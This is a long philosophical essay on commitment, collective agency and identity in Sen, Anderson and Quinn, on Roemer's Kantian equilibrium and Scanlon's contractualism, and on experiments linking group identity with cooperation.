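Quinn's *Don't Explain* comments on an essay about philanthropy by Paul Lewis, who uses collective agency and identity to make sense of Sen's idea of commitment. Quinn asks whether anyone can explain commitment without explaining it away. Economists typically explain apparent selflessness by finding an interest behind it, as in the saying that honesty is the best policy.

He adds that these explanations sometimes rely on the unselfish motives they are meant to replace. Suppose two selfish farmers know that they will clear the ditch exactly ten times, and each knows that the other is selfish. Neither has anything to lose by staying at home on the tenth Saturday, so neither can gain by working on the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier Saturday. But if each thinks that the other might be a genuine cooperator, both may work for much of the ten weeks. Self-interest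 then explains what they do only because they believe that some people act from other motives.

Quinn's main argument is a dilemma about groups. If the members merely share an aim, each farmer acts against her own preferences by working, but the pair gets what it wants, so the act still serves an interest, though it is now the group's. Anderson avoids this by requiring members to accept only considerations that each would accept as reasons for everyone. But a person who can deliberate like this must already be able to set her preferences aside. Taking part in a collective agent is then an example of commitment, so it can't explain commitment.

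Quinn makes the same argument about identity. If a woman keeps a group's rules because she wants to belong to it, she is getting something she wants. If her identity goes deeper than that, it seems to express a commitment she already has. A scientist identifies with people who care about the truth, but not with those who call themselves scientists and ignore the standards of science. Quinn thinks it at least as plausible that the scientist's commitment to these standards explains her loyalty as the reverse.

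Quinn seems too quick to conclude that acts done for a shared aim only appear selfless. A soldier who dies to save his platoon gets nothing from its survival, and it would be odd to call him self-interested because the platoon benefits. Shared aims can therefore explain real sacrifice, but they don't distinguish a platoon from a cartel, whose managers also give something up for their group.

Anderson's account is harder to defend against him. It can assume that people *can* act on shared reasons without being circular, since any theory of what people should do assumes that they are able to do it. But Anderson also has to show that people *should* give this much weight to what others could accept. If someone asks why she should, answering that this is what it means to be part of a "we" tells her nothing new.

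The same difficulty affects the idea of being human. In *Sen's Identities*, Appiah (2008) argues that seeing someone as having an identity means thinking that certain norms apply to him. We can know that a man has Polish ancestors without thinking that he should do anything about it. But if we see him as having a Polish identity, we think there are things he ought or ought not to do because he is Polish. These norms need not be moral. Appiah says most Americans think men ought not to wear lipstick, but few think it would be wicked for them to do so.

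If "human being" only describes a kind of creature, a torturer is as human as his victim, and nothing follows about how he should treat her. If it means someone who ought to respect other human beings, it follows that he should respect her, but only because the definition already contains that moral norm. Pauer-Studer makes this objection to Korsgaard, who she thinks relies on a "morally loaded sense of humanity".

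Widening the group doesn't solve the problem either. Quinn observes in a note that groups can act selflessly too, so anyone who explains an individual's sacrifice by a group's interest will need a larger group to explain that group's sacrifice. Humanity looks like the last group in the series, but human beings can choose to protect an endangered species even if this lowers their own welfare, and no wider human group's interest could explain that choice.

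### Reasons that don't depend on identity

Quinn prefers a much simpler explanation, that people sometimes do what morality calls for because morality calls for it. He knows that many social scientists won't accept this as an explanation. They can make sense of "if you want a clear ditch, you ought to dig", but not of an "ought" that applies regardless of what a person wants.

Following the philosophers Jean Hampton and Charles Larmore, Quinn recommends realism about reasons. Realists think there are facts about what people have reason to do, and that these facts don't depend on what people want or who they take themselves to be. Quinn quotes Larmore's claim in *The Autonomy of Morality* (2008) that "reason just is our responsiveness to reasons". On this view, the man who meets the lost child finds that he has a reason to help her, just as he might find that he has evidence for a belief,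 and he doesn't need to give himself a law.

A realist can still give identity a role. In *Comment on Scanlon on Identity*, Raz agrees with Thomas Scanlon that identities can give people reasons for action, and adds that they give reasons to others too. But Scanlon holds that they can't do this on their own. For example, being a father may give a man a reason to go to his daughter's concert, and may give his employer a reason to let him leave early. Both reasons seem to depend on the fact that it is good for children when their parents turn up. Being her father then helps determine which reasons he has, but doesn't fully explain why they are reasons.

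If realism is true, moral reasons don't depend on anyone adopting an identity, but it doesn't follow that rationality and morality coincide. Sidgwick also thought he could see directly that his basic principles were true, yet two of them conflicted. The child's need gives the man a reason to stop and the interview gives him a reason to walk on, so a realist has to say which is stronger. And if the man looks at the child and sees no reason to help, a realist can tell him that he is missing something but may have no further argument to offer.

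### Do Anderson's later methods assume equality?

Anderson took up a related problem in her 2014 and 2016 essays on moral progress. She asks how we can know that the abolition of slavery was an improvement without simply judging the past by our present beliefs. She and the philosopher Philip Kitcher, in his 2021 book, both answer by looking at how people reach their moral beliefs. We trust a medicine more if it has passed a double-blind trial, because the method guards against bias. For a similar reason, we should distrust moral views that powerful people reach by consulting one another, which Anderson calls "authoritarian moral inquiry". She thinks a better inquiry would let everyone affected take part and would use "experiments in living", in which people try out a practice and assess its good and bad effects on everyone.

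Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, are sympathetic to this approach but argue that it tacitly assumes a moral premise, which they call *moral universalism*. This is the view that all human beings have equal moral standing because they are human, whatever our relationship with them and whether or not we share beliefs, feelings or a joint project. People can accept this and still have special duties to their families and friends. Blunden and Lane find the premise in Anderson's remark that "the key to moral insight is receptiveness to others in their full humanity".

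A slaveholder could agree that an inquiry should hear everyone whose interests matter, but deny that the interests of the people he enslaves matter. To convince him that his inquiry is biased, Anderson seems to need the premise that people are equal, which he rejects. She can't take that premise for granted, because belief in it is a fairly recent moral change, and her method was meant to tell us whether such changes are progress.

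Anderson could answer that enslaved people know things about slavery that their owners don't. Anyone who wanted the truth would then have reason to listen to them, as a medical researcher has reason to listen to patients. This is a good argument for hearing their evidence, but the slaveholder could accept everything they told him about their suffering and still give it less weight than his own profits. He is wrong about how much their suffering matters, and evidence about the suffering won't correct that unless he already thinks it matters equally.

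These later essays are about how societies learn, while Anderson's 2001 paper is about what it is rational for a person to do. In both, she tries to avoid starting from a moral principle and relies on bringing more people into the deliberation, so the objection seems to apply to the earlier paper too. Her universalizability test gives every member of a group the same power to reject a reason, but many groups don't work like that. In some families the father's agreement matters more than anyone else's, yet all the members think of the family as "we". A person can therefore identify with a group without regarding its members as equals, and Anderson adds a moral premise when she makes equality part of collective agency.

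Universalism also fits awkwardly with an account based on identity. If the customers have a claim on the cartel's managers only once the managers identify with them, the customers' standing depends on a relationship, whereas under universalism it does not.

Blunden and Lane defend universalism differently, with a *pragmatic genealogy*, an account of how an idea arose and what need it meets. They argue that universalist norms help strangers cooperate in large, anonymous societies. Size alone doesn't produce such norms, because clans can organize many people while remaining hostile to outsiders. Blunden and Lane think the pressure towards universalism probably arose in Western Europe, where the Catholic Church began to restrict marriage between cousins in the fifth century. The restrictions weakened clans, so people had to find ways of trusting strangers.

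On their account, the norms bring these benefits only if people accept them for their own sake. Strangers have little reason to trust a trader who treats them fairly only when it pays. This makes their use of Anderson's 2001 paper slightly paradoxical. They quote the line "by envisioning alternatives, we convert dogmas into tools" and set out to show that universalism is the tool that suits us best, but it works only if people stop thinking of it as a tool.

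Blunden and Lane say that their account vindicates universalism without morally justifying it. They address people who depend on cooperation with strangers and who believe in universalism but have begun to doubt it. Their account may well restore these people's confidence, but it does not address a slaveholder who never believed in equality and prospers without it.

### Sen on open impartiality

Sen (2001) replied to Anderson, Pettit and Scanlon together in *Symposium on Amartya Sen's philosophy*, writing that they had "powerfully defended" him in some respects and "engagingly challenged" him in others. His later work on justice gives identity a smaller role than Anderson does.

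Sen (2014), in *Justice and Identity*, notes wide agreement that justice requires people to look beyond the simplest identity, that of "being just oneself". There is less agreement about how far beyond it they must look, and he warns against stopping at nationality or citizenship. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he connects this with a distinction between two kinds of impartiality. Under *closed* impartiality, people treat the members of a group fairly but consult only them. Sen's main example is Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles for their own society without knowing their place in it. Under *open* impartiality, people also consider how things look to outsiders, as Adam Smith recommended when he asked people to imagine an impartial spectator.

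Outsiders matter partly because a group's decisions may affect them. Sen also thinks their views can reveal prejudices that everyone in the group shares. Smith's example was the killing of newborn babies in ancient Greece, which even Plato and Aristotle accepted. An Athenian who consulted only other Athenians might never have found a reason to question it.

Until the group includes all of humanity, Anderson's test is a form of closed impartiality, so a cartel's managers can pass it among themselves. Anderson responds by widening the group, whereas Sen would have the managers listen to their customers without first having to think of them as part of "we".

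Sen also describes obligations that need no shared identity. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a traveller helps a wounded man from a community hostile to his own. In Sen's reading, the event itself connects the two, because the Samaritan found the man and saw that he needed help. Sen also takes from the Buddha the idea that power can create obligations. A mother has duties to her child because she can do things for the child that it can't do for itself. These ideas explain the lost child's claim on the man well, because he is there and can help, whichever groups they belong to. They explain less well what each of 8 billion people should do about a problem that none of them can solve alone. Anderson's question "What should we do?" is more useful there.

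### Critical reflection without morality

Pauer-Studer wants to keep Sen's demand that people examine their goals, without claiming that anyone who does so must accept morality. Hume thought reason only finds the means to whatever a person wants, so a person who would let the whole world be destroyed to save her finger from a scratch would not be going against reason. Strong Kantians think reason includes the moral law. Pauer-Studer looks for a "middle ground", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In her view, a rational person takes effective means to her ends and also examines the ends themselves, by standards that may include prudence, politeness and morality.

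Anyone who acts must therefore accept some standards, but they need not be moral ones. Pauer-Studer still thinks one identity lies behind all the others, that of a critically reflective agent, but she gives it no moral content. When people disagree about values, she wants them to argue about those values directly rather than try to settle the matter by building their own answer into a theory of who we are.

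This view makes it easy to understand how the Mafioso can be a competent agent and still do wrong, but it is less clear which ends it rules out. Pauer-Studer says that coherence between a person's ends and her standards is enough. But the man who wants to cut off his toes might coherently believe that toes are ugly and that beauty matters more than walking. If Pauer-Studer still calls him irrational, she has to say that some ends are bad whatever standards a person accepts, which is close to Larmore's view. If she doesn't, she has to accept that he is rational, much as Street accepted that Caligula was.

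A reflective egoist presents the same problem. His standards may be coherent, and by those standards it is a mistake to keep a promise when doing so is against his interests. Under the middle position, then, even the modest claim that reason always permits the moral act holds only for people whose standards already give morality enough weight.

### A reason of one's own

Identity theorists have a good answer to these critics, which is that a reason must be one that the agent can recognize as her own. In defending Sen, Pauer-Studer says that goals become a person's own when she endorses them, and this seems true of principles too. The football fan may hear that the other passengers deserve some peace, but he can't act on this unless he sees it as a reason for *him*, perhaps because he remembers being tired on a late train himself. If he is quiet only because a guard is watching, he is avoiding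 trouble and not following the principle.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a demanding version of this idea in "Internal and External Reasons" (1980). He held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to be motivated to do it by reasoning soundly from the motives she already has. An identity theorist can accept this condition and try to show that moral reasons meet it. She hopes to show that what the fan, the farmer and the Mafioso already care about can lead them to see other people's claims as reasons.

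A realist will object that this makes duties too easy to escape, because a callous person could have fewer reasons to help than a kind one. People can miss a reason as they can miss a piece of evidence, so the man may have a reason to help the child even if nothing he cares about would ever lead him to see it.

But someone can have a reason and not be irrational for ignoring it. A detective who has never seen the bloodstained glove isn't irrational to suspect the wrong man, although the glove is evidence against someone else. Similarly, a man who can't see the child's need as a reason may be callous without being irrational. If that is right, identity can affect whether ignoring the child is a failure of *rationality*, but it doesn't create her claim. Once the man thinks of her as one of "us", he can see the reason he already had. If he also judges that it outweighs the interview, walking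 on would be irrational as well as wrong.

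## Is what is rational for all of humanity always morally right?

A group can get what it wants and still wrong some of its members, or outsiders. If everyone came to think of humanity as "we", the man would stop for the lost child and the cartel's managers would take their customers into account, but humanity could still commit such wrongs. Whether it would do so depends partly on how its members reason together, and the economist John Roemer has worked out one way of reasoning together in detail.

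### Roemer's Kantian equilibrium

In *How we cooperate … perhaps*, Roemer (2015) has each player ask, on her own behalf, which action she would most like all the players to take. If they all give the same answer, that action is a *simple Kantian equilibrium*. For example, two neighbours may build a house together because each needs somewhere to live, and Roemer thinks neither has to care about the other's welfare to do it.

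His main example is a shared fishery. In a small version with invented numbers, two people fish the same lake and each keeps her catch. An hour's fishing brings in 13 fish, minus one for every hour the two of them fish that day in total. Each fisher dislikes an hour's work as much as losing one fish.

A fisher whose neighbour fishes for 4 hours gains *e*(8 − *e*) from fishing for *e* hours, which is highest when *e* is 4. Four hours each is therefore a Nash equilibrium. If she instead asks how long she would like both of them to fish, she compares values of *e*(12 − 2*e*), which is highest when *e* is 3.

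| | Hours each | Fish per hour | Fish each | Gain each, after subtracting work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | 4 | 5 | 20 | 16 |
| **Simple Kantian equilibrium** | 3 | 7 | 21 | 18 |

Fishers work less and catch more when each imagines the others making the same choice. A fisher deciding whether to stay another hour normally counts the fall in her own catch but ignores the fall in her neighbour's. When she imagines both of them staying, his extra hour reduces her catch by as much as hers would reduce his, so she takes the harm into account without having to care about him.

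In *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, Roemer (2018) proves that a simple Kantian equilibrium is Pareto-efficient whenever an increase in one player's action always helps the others, or always harms them. But players who differ usually have no such equilibrium. For example, a strong fisher and a frail one would disagree about how long everyone should fish.

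The definition in Roemer's *Kantian Equilibrium* (2010) allows for these differences. In a *multiplicative Kantian equilibrium*, no player would prefer that everyone's contribution be multiplied by the same factor. Someone considering fishing 10% longer asks whether she would like everyone to fish 10% longer. If the players contribute *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on, each player's payoff from *rE*₁, *rE*₂ and so on must be highest when *r* is 1. These equilibria are efficient under the same condition, as long as everyone contributes something.

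### Efficiency without justice

Suppose one family has always kept another off the lake for most of the day, so that the first fishes for 5 hours and the second for 1. The total is still 6 hours, and each hour still brings in 7 fish. The first family gains 30 and the second gains 6. If both multiplied their hours by *r*, they would gain 5*r*(12 − 6*r*) and *r*(12 − 6*r*), which are both highest when *r* is 1. Neither family would like everyone to fish proportionally more or less, so this is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, and it is also efficient. Yet the second family gains only a fifth as much as the first, and far less than the 16 it would gain if both fished as they pleased.

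With these simple payoffs, any division of the six hours passes the test. Kordonis (2016) objects in *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* that Roemer's equilibrium depends on the status quo. He also doubts that someone who does very badly out of an efficient outcome would cooperate when she could do better by acting alone.

If both families tired at the same rate as the day went on, only an equal division would pass. But the inequality can also come from wealth. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality*, study two people who can each pay towards something that benefits both, such as a park. In their model, each person ranks outcomes by the size of the park multiplied by the money she has left. Suppose that one has 10 and the other has 20:

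| | Poorer person pays | Richer person pays | Park | Poorer person's score | Richer person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| **Kantian, scaling what each pays** | 5 | 10 | 15 | 75 | 150 |
| **Kantian, scaling what each keeps** | 2.5 | 12.5 | 15 | 112.5 | 112.5 |

If they ask how they would like everyone's payment to change, each ends up paying half of what she has. The result is efficient, but the poorer person would prefer the Nash equilibrium. She gains from this kind of cooperation only when the richer person has less than 1.25 times as much as she does.

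They could instead ask how they would like the amount that everyone *keeps* to change. Keeping 7.5 each passes that test, and both do better than in the Nash equilibrium. Many less equal divisions of the 15 they keep between them also pass, because the test fixes only the total. "What if we all did the same?" has no definite answer until people agree on what counts as the same. Here the richer person prefers one reading and the poorer person the other.

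Countries that cut pollution face a similar choice. They could all scale either their cuts or their spending by the same proportion. *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) gives an example in which scaling cuts yields a payoff of 2.19 for a country that can cut pollution cheaply and 1.83 for one that can't, while scaling spending yields 2.03 for each.

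In a third paper, *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (2026), they show how far this freedom extends. Suppose a planner sets a minimum contribution for each person, and people apply Roemer's test only to what they contribute above it. In a broad class of games, the planner can make any efficient outcome in which everyone contributes a Kantian equilibrium, even a grossly unfair one.

Roemer treats efficiency and distribution as separate questions. In his model of market socialism, the state taxes income at a flat rate and shares the revenue equally. Suppose the rate is 40%. A worker who earns another 100 keeps 60, which may not seem worth the effort. But if she asks whether she would want everyone to earn another 100, she also counts the extra 40 each person would get back. High taxes therefore don't discourage her from working. Citizens can even out incomes as much as they like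 without losing efficiency, but they still have to decide how much evening out justice requires.

Anderson's question goes further than Roemer's, because she asks whether everyone could accept the reasons behind an arrangement. The second family does not have to accept "We have always had five of the six hours" as a reason. If humanity reasoned in Roemer's way, it might preserve old injustices very efficiently, but Anderson's approach would at least require it to defend them to the people who suffer from them.

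### Burdening a few for the sake of many

People who identify with humanity also need a way to combine their gains and losses. In Kordonis's model, each person imagines a group whose members must all follow the same strategy, and looks for the strategy that is best for the group. But "best" can mean the lowest average loss, as the economist John Harsanyi proposed, or the lowest loss for the worst-off member, in the spirit of Rawls. The model can represent either by changing one number, but being a group doesn't determine what that number should be.

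Aiming for the highest average can justify terrible burdens on individuals. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagines that equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. His rescuers would have to interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Suppose that 10 million viewers would each lose 1 unit if the match were interrupted, and that Jones would lose 100,000 if he had to wait until it ended. The viewers' losses add up to a hundred times his, so a group that wanted the highest total, and therefore the highest average, would let the match finish.

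Scanlon thinks they must rescue Jones at once. On his test, an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. We apply the test by comparing individual people's objections. Jones can object to a rule that leaves him in agony for the rest of the match, while a viewer can object only to missing part of it. The viewers can't add their objections together, because no one suffers the combined loss.

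Anderson's demand for shareable reasons seems to protect Jones in much the same way, but this depends largely on what "could" means. A devoted football fan in Jones's place *could* accept that the match should go on, just as the wife who thought only of her family could accept 2 units out of 13. Scanlon asks what people could reasonably *reject* partly because someone's willingness to sacrifice herself doesn't show that others may demand the sacrifice.

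Scanlon can reply to a critic who suspects that "reasonably" might assume the moral answer in advance by pointing out that Jones objects because of his pain, not because he claims a prior right to be rescued. The test does assume that each person's objection deserves consideration, which an egoist would deny, but anyone who identifies with humanity in Anderson's sense already accepts this.

Scanlon's test has more trouble when the objections are equally strong. Of the three children in the burning building, the child who is alone loses as much by dying as either of the other two. If we compare them one at a time, there seems to be no reason to go to the room with two. Scanlon answers that the second child in that room could reasonably object if rescuers treated the choice as a tie, because they would then be acting just as they would if she weren't there. His critics reply that this lets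 numbers count after all. But Scanlon uses numbers only when the individual objections are already comparable, so they don't always decide whom to save.

The timing of the agreement matters too. Suppose people choose a rule before the match, when each of the 10 million is equally likely to be the one in the transmitter room. A rule against interrupting the match then gives each of them a 1 in 10 million chance of losing 100,000, an expected loss of 0.01. In return, each avoids losing 1 if someone has an accident. All of them, including Jones, could accept that rule out of self-interest.

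We accept something like this when we build roads. A few people will die on them, but nearly everyone gains more from being able to travel than they risk. Philosophers who share Scanlon's approach disagree about whether the same argument settles Jones's case, where the rescuers know who is suffering and could stop it in minutes. If people have an equal chance of occupying every position and judge a rule only by what they can expect from it, they will favour the rule with the highest average benefit, which brings back the reasoning Scanlon wanted to avoid. The demand for shared reasons therefore protects Jones only if he may object *as Jones*, after the accident.

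### When others don't do their part

Both fishers do best if each stops after 3 hours. But if one fisher's neighbour expects her to stop then, he does best by fishing for 4.5 hours. He then gains 20.25 and she gains 13.5, which is less than the 16 she would have gained if neither had held back.

Caring about the total would make things worse for her. If her neighbour is going to fish for 4.5 hours whatever she does, the total gain is highest when she cuts her own time to 1.5 hours, in which case he gains 27 and she gains 9. If only some people cared about humanity's total gain, they would keep having to make up for everyone else.

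In other cases, being the only one to follow the ideal rule is dangerous as well as unfair. All countries might be safer and richer if they all disbanded their armies, but a country that did so on its own might be invaded.

Roemer thinks people ask his Kantian question when experience or custom gives them reason to trust one another. He doesn't claim that it is rational to ask it in a truly one-off game with no basis for trust. In *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, he also admits that he has been ambiguous about whether this way of choosing is rational or moral.

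He uses the term *conditional Kantians* for people who do their part only if enough others do. A few holdouts can have a large effect on them. Suppose 100 workers are considering a strike. The first will strike whatever happens, the second if one other person does, the third if two others do, and so on. All 100 will then strike. But if the 51st worker refuses, the 52nd never sees the 51 strikers she is waiting for, and only 50 people strike.

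Kordonis allows for partial compliance differently, by having each person imagine that only a fraction of the others will follow her strategy. In his fishing game, which has a very large number of fishers, each chooses an effort of 1/3 if she thinks only of herself, 2/7 if she imagines half of the others acting with her, and 1/4 if she imagines all of them doing so. Each fisher's group exists only in her mind, so she may include a neighbour who doesn't include her.

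A rule such as "do your part if enough others do theirs" protects people from exploitation, and everyone could probably accept it. But people can all obey it while doing nothing. If each country waits for the others to cut emissions, none breaks the rule, and the planet keeps warming. A rule for humanity therefore has to specify who should go first, or require people to help create the assurance they are waiting for.

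It must also say what people should do when someone else has failed. Two strangers pass a pond where two children are drowning. Each could easily save one child, but one stranger walks away. The philosopher Liam Murphy argues that a person's duty to do good shouldn't become more demanding because others neglect theirs. This seems to imply that the stranger who stayed may leave after saving one child.

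Scanlon's test suggests why that would be wrong. The rescuer has a complaint against the man who walked away, but not against the second child, who could reasonably reject any rule that let her drown over a question of fairness between adults. The fisher's case is different because her neighbour can't reasonably object if she goes back to 4 hours when he breaks their agreement. Unfair treatment can excuse someone from making sacrifices for the person who cheated, but it is a weaker excuse for abandoning someone who didn't.

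Climate change combines the two cases. Those who pollute freely have no claim on others' restraint, but the people who will lose their homes do. The comparison with the pond has limits, because a single rescue is soon over, whereas a person could spend her whole life making up for polluters, and at some point she could reasonably refuse.

### Could humanity endorse special duties?

The standpoint of all humanity seemed to allow friendship, and to allow parents to save their own children first. Humanity also has a practical reason to endorse special duties as a general rule. Parents usually know what their children need and are there when a child wakes in the night. If each adult divided her care equally among all the world's children, each child would get too little to notice.

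The philosopher Robert Goodin defended special duties in this way in 1988, though his main subject was duties to fellow citizens. He sees special duties as a way of assigning everyone's general duties to particular people. If no one is assigned to a person, the duty falls back on everyone else. Goodin draws this conclusion about refugees, and it applies equally to orphans.

Critics think this gives the wrong reason for family love. Bernard Williams considered a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man first works out that morality permits people in his situation to save their wives, Williams thinks he has had "one thought too many". Goodin's defenders can answer that the man doesn't need to think about humanity during the rescue. When people have time to reflect, they can ask whether everyone could accept the rule, and when they don't, they can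 act out of love.

Special duties can also defeat their own purpose. When two parents in a Prisoner's Dilemma each do what is best for their own child, each child gets 3 instead of 4. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that ordinary morality should be revised to tell such parents to do what would be best for all their children if they all did it. Competition for school places is similar. If every family pays a tutor to help its child win one of a hundred places, a hundred children still get in, and all the families are poorer.

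The rule also has to be acceptable to people who gain little from it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has examined the objection that special duties give extra help to people who already enjoy close relationships, at the expense of those who don't. A child whose parents can't afford a tutor could reasonably reject a rule that let other parents buy up all the places at a school. She would have much less reason to object if the school chose its pupils by lot, or if the state paid for extra lessons. Humanity could therefore endorse special duties, but only alongside institutions that limit the harm they do to others. Those institutions wouldn't need to limit things parents do that harm no other child, such as reading bedtime stories.

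### Animals and endangered species

When the two fishers cooperate, they catch 42 fish a day instead of 40. This is better for both people but worse for the two extra fish, which have no part in the decision.

Kant's kingdom of ends is a community of rational beings, which isn't quite the same as humanity. It would include a rational visitor from another planet, while a newborn baby, though human, can't yet make laws for anyone. Fish and dogs are outside both communities. According to *A direct Kantian duty to animals*, Kant held that animals have only "relative value" because they lack rational wills, and that people who think they have duties *to* animals are mistaken about who is owed those duties. *Korsgaard on animals and ethics* quotes his example of a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work. Kant says the man violates no duty to the dog but damages his own humanity, since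 people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people.

Korsgaard accepts much of Kant's theory but thinks that the man wrongs the dog. She developed her argument in a lecture, *Fellow Creatures* (2004), and in a 2018 book of the same name. Sebo (2019) describes the book as expanding her earlier theory about valuing rational beings. She holds that things are good only because they are good *for* some creature, and that much of what people pursue is good for them because they are animals, not because they can reason.

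Kant assumed that moral laws protect only the beings who can make them. Korsgaard answers that the people who make these laws also claim protection for themselves as animals. She concludes that "every animal must be regarded as an end in herself", a line that The Philosophers' Magazine's *Fellow Creatures* quotes from her book.

*Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (2021) objects that "recognized as good by everyone" can mean two things. Everyone may agree that relief from pain is good for anyone in pain, including a dog. It doesn't follow that the dog's relief is part of a shared good that everyone has reason to pursue.

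This resembles the egoist's answer to Korsgaard about other people's reasons, but it helps someone who already identifies with humanity much less. She accepts that a stranger's pain gives her a reason to act, so she has to explain why a dog's pain doesn't. She might answer that the stranger can deliberate with her about what "we" should do and the dog can't. But a baby can't either, and she doesn't think the baby's pain matters only because of its effect on adults.

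Anderson's test needs adjusting to cover animals, because a dog cannot accept or reject a reason. Scanlon considers letting a trustee object on an animal's behalf, much as an adult would have to for a baby. A trustee for the old dog could surely reject a rule that let its owner shoot it for convenience. A trustee for the fish in the lake would have a harder job, because a family may depend on them for food.

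Quinn's example of people who give up some of their own welfare to save an endangered species raises a different problem. If humanity's only aim is its own welfare, these people are making a mistake. On Anderson's account, they need not be mistaken, because a group can act on any reason its members share. "If we drain this marsh, there will never be another of these birds" is a reason people all over the world could accept, even if the marsh would be worth more to them as farmland.

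It is less clear whether morality *requires* the sacrifice. In Korsgaard's argument, each bird has a claim, but a species is not a creature that can suffer or enjoy its life. Suppose 50 rare birds share an island with 5,000 rats that eat their eggs, and conservationists can save the species only by poisoning the rats. If every animal's good matters, it is hard to see why the rats should die for the birds, since rarity doesn't strengthen a creature's claim in Korsgaard's argument.

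The farmers near the marsh could also reasonably reject the plan if they alone lost their land so that the rest of humanity could keep the birds. They would have less reason to reject it if everyone helped compensate them. Nobody can compensate the rats, so the conservationists would need a reason for poisoning them that a trustee for the rats could not reasonably reject.

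## Can people identify with all of humanity, and does it change how they act?

Anderson holds that people are rationally permitted to identify with all of humanity. This permission would matter little if nobody could identify that way, or if doing so didn't change how people act. Psychologists and economists can test both possibilities. They can't test whether reason requires people to identify with humanity, because an egoist who learns that others think of humanity as "we" still has to decide whether to join them.

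### Strangers who become a group

The classic experiments used small groups. Over ten years, Robyn Dawes, John Orbell and Alphons van de Kragt tested more than 1,000 students and townspeople in three American states. *Selfishness examined* (Caporael, Dawes and colleagues, 1989) reviews the results. In one game, nine strangers each received $5 and chose in secret whether to keep it or give it up. If at least five gave, all nine got a $10 bonus, so a giver left with $10 and a keeper with $15. The share who gave was 47% when the players couldn't talk and 84% when they could talk for up to ten minutes first. All ten groups that could talk earned the bonus.

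Talking probably did more than reassure people that their money wouldn't go to waste. A separate experiment, with groups of seven who couldn't talk, suggests that such reassurance has a small effect. Under the ordinary rules, 51% gave. When the experimenters promised to refund gifts that failed to secure the bonus, 58% gave, and when keepers could earn no more than givers, 87% did. The temptation to free ride held people back more than the fear of losing their money did.

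The experimenters also asked people in the groups of nine how many others they expected to give. After a discussion, only 8% of givers predicted a number that would make their own $5 decide whether the group got the bonus. Nearly all the rest expected enough others to give without them. In that case an egoist should keep her money, and so should an altruist, because the group ends up with $110 if five people give and only $90 if all nine do. The givers behaved more like someone who applies Anderson's test and votes even in a safe seat. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people made their forecasts after choosing and may have assumed that others had chosen as they had.

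Another version was closer to the farmers' game. Five people, picked by lot from a group of nine, each chose whether to give or keep their money, and each got the bonus only if the other four all gave. Their own gift never helped them, so keeping the money left them $5 better off whatever the others did. Without discussion, 28% gave, compared with 24 out of 25 after a discussion. No belief about the others could have made giving selfishly rational, although the givers may still have been counting on one another.

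Caporael and colleagues think discussion works by making people identify with their group. To test this, the experimenters put seven people in each of two rooms and gave everyone $6. Anyone who gave up her $6 provided $2 for each of six other people, either in her own room or in the other one. In half of the groups, the experimenters switched the room that would benefit just before people chose:

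| Who people first thought would benefit | Who would actually benefit | Gave without discussion | Gave after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own room | Own room | 38% | 79% |
| Own room | Other room | 30% | 59% |
| Other room | Own room | 45% | 32% |
| Other room | Other room | 20% | 29% |

Discussion doubled giving when the money was always going to people in the same room, but had much less effect when it was always going to people in the other room. This counts against the idea that talking merely awakens people's consciences, since that should also lead them to give more to strangers in the other room.

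The two groups that faced a switch are harder to explain. After discussing gifts to their own room, 59% still gave when the money went to the other room. People who had discussed gifts to the other room gave less often to their own than people who hadn't talked at all. Both groups seem to have carried out what they had settled on together, rather than simply favouring whoever they had talked to. This fits Gilbert's idea that people become a "we" by committing themselves to a joint action. Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes, who published this work in 1988, also reported that promises were associated with more cooperation only in groups where every member had promised.

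These experiments therefore distinguish cooperation from selfish calculation quite well. They show less clearly whether people cooperated because they identified with their group or because they had promised to, and the experimenters inferred this identification without measuring it directly.

In experiments published in 1984, the psychologists Marilynn Brewer and Roderick Kramer tried to change which group people identified with by emphasizing either what everyone sharing a resource had in common or what divided them into subgroups. People generally took less when they were thinking of the whole group. In a follow-up with 88 students, some decided how much to take from a common pool and others decided how much to contribute to it, with the same possible outcomes. But in large groups, as the pool ran down, emphasizing the shared identity had opposite effects in the two versions. This makes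 it harder to claim simply that a sense of "we" produces cooperation, though it is consistent with Bacharach's view that people's reasoning depends on how they frame a situation.

### Humanity as the group

In 2012, Sam McFarland and two colleagues published the Identification With All Humanity scale. People answer nine questions about their community, their country and "all humans everywhere", and researchers estimate how strongly they identify with humanity after accounting for their identification with the two smaller groups. According to *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct*, such identification is more than an absence of prejudice.

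But *Further Examination of the Factor Structure and Validity* finds that some of the scale's items concern identification in the ordinary sense, while others concern helping, responsibility and loyalty, and that the latter strongly influence the scale's links with other traits and attitudes. If a woman says she wants to help people everywhere and then gives to a famine appeal, her gift shows that she meant it, but not that thinking of humanity as "we" led her to give. Quinn had the same worry about using identity to explain commitment, since the identity may already include the commitment.

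The economist Nancy Buchan and her colleagues avoided this problem by asking only how attached people felt to the world as a whole, how strongly they defined themselves as members of it, and how close they felt to its other members. They also observed what people did with real money. *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023) analyses the choices of about 1,100 adults in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. In the main experiment, each person divided ten tokens, worth about 50 cents each, among three accounts. She kept the full value of any token she put in her personal account. A token in the local account paid half a token to each of four people from her area, including her. A token in the world account paid a quarter of a token to each of 12 people, including her and eight people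 from two other countries. Each person earned most by keeping everything, but everyone would get 10 tokens if all did that, 20 if all gave everything to the local account, and 30 if all gave everything to the world account.

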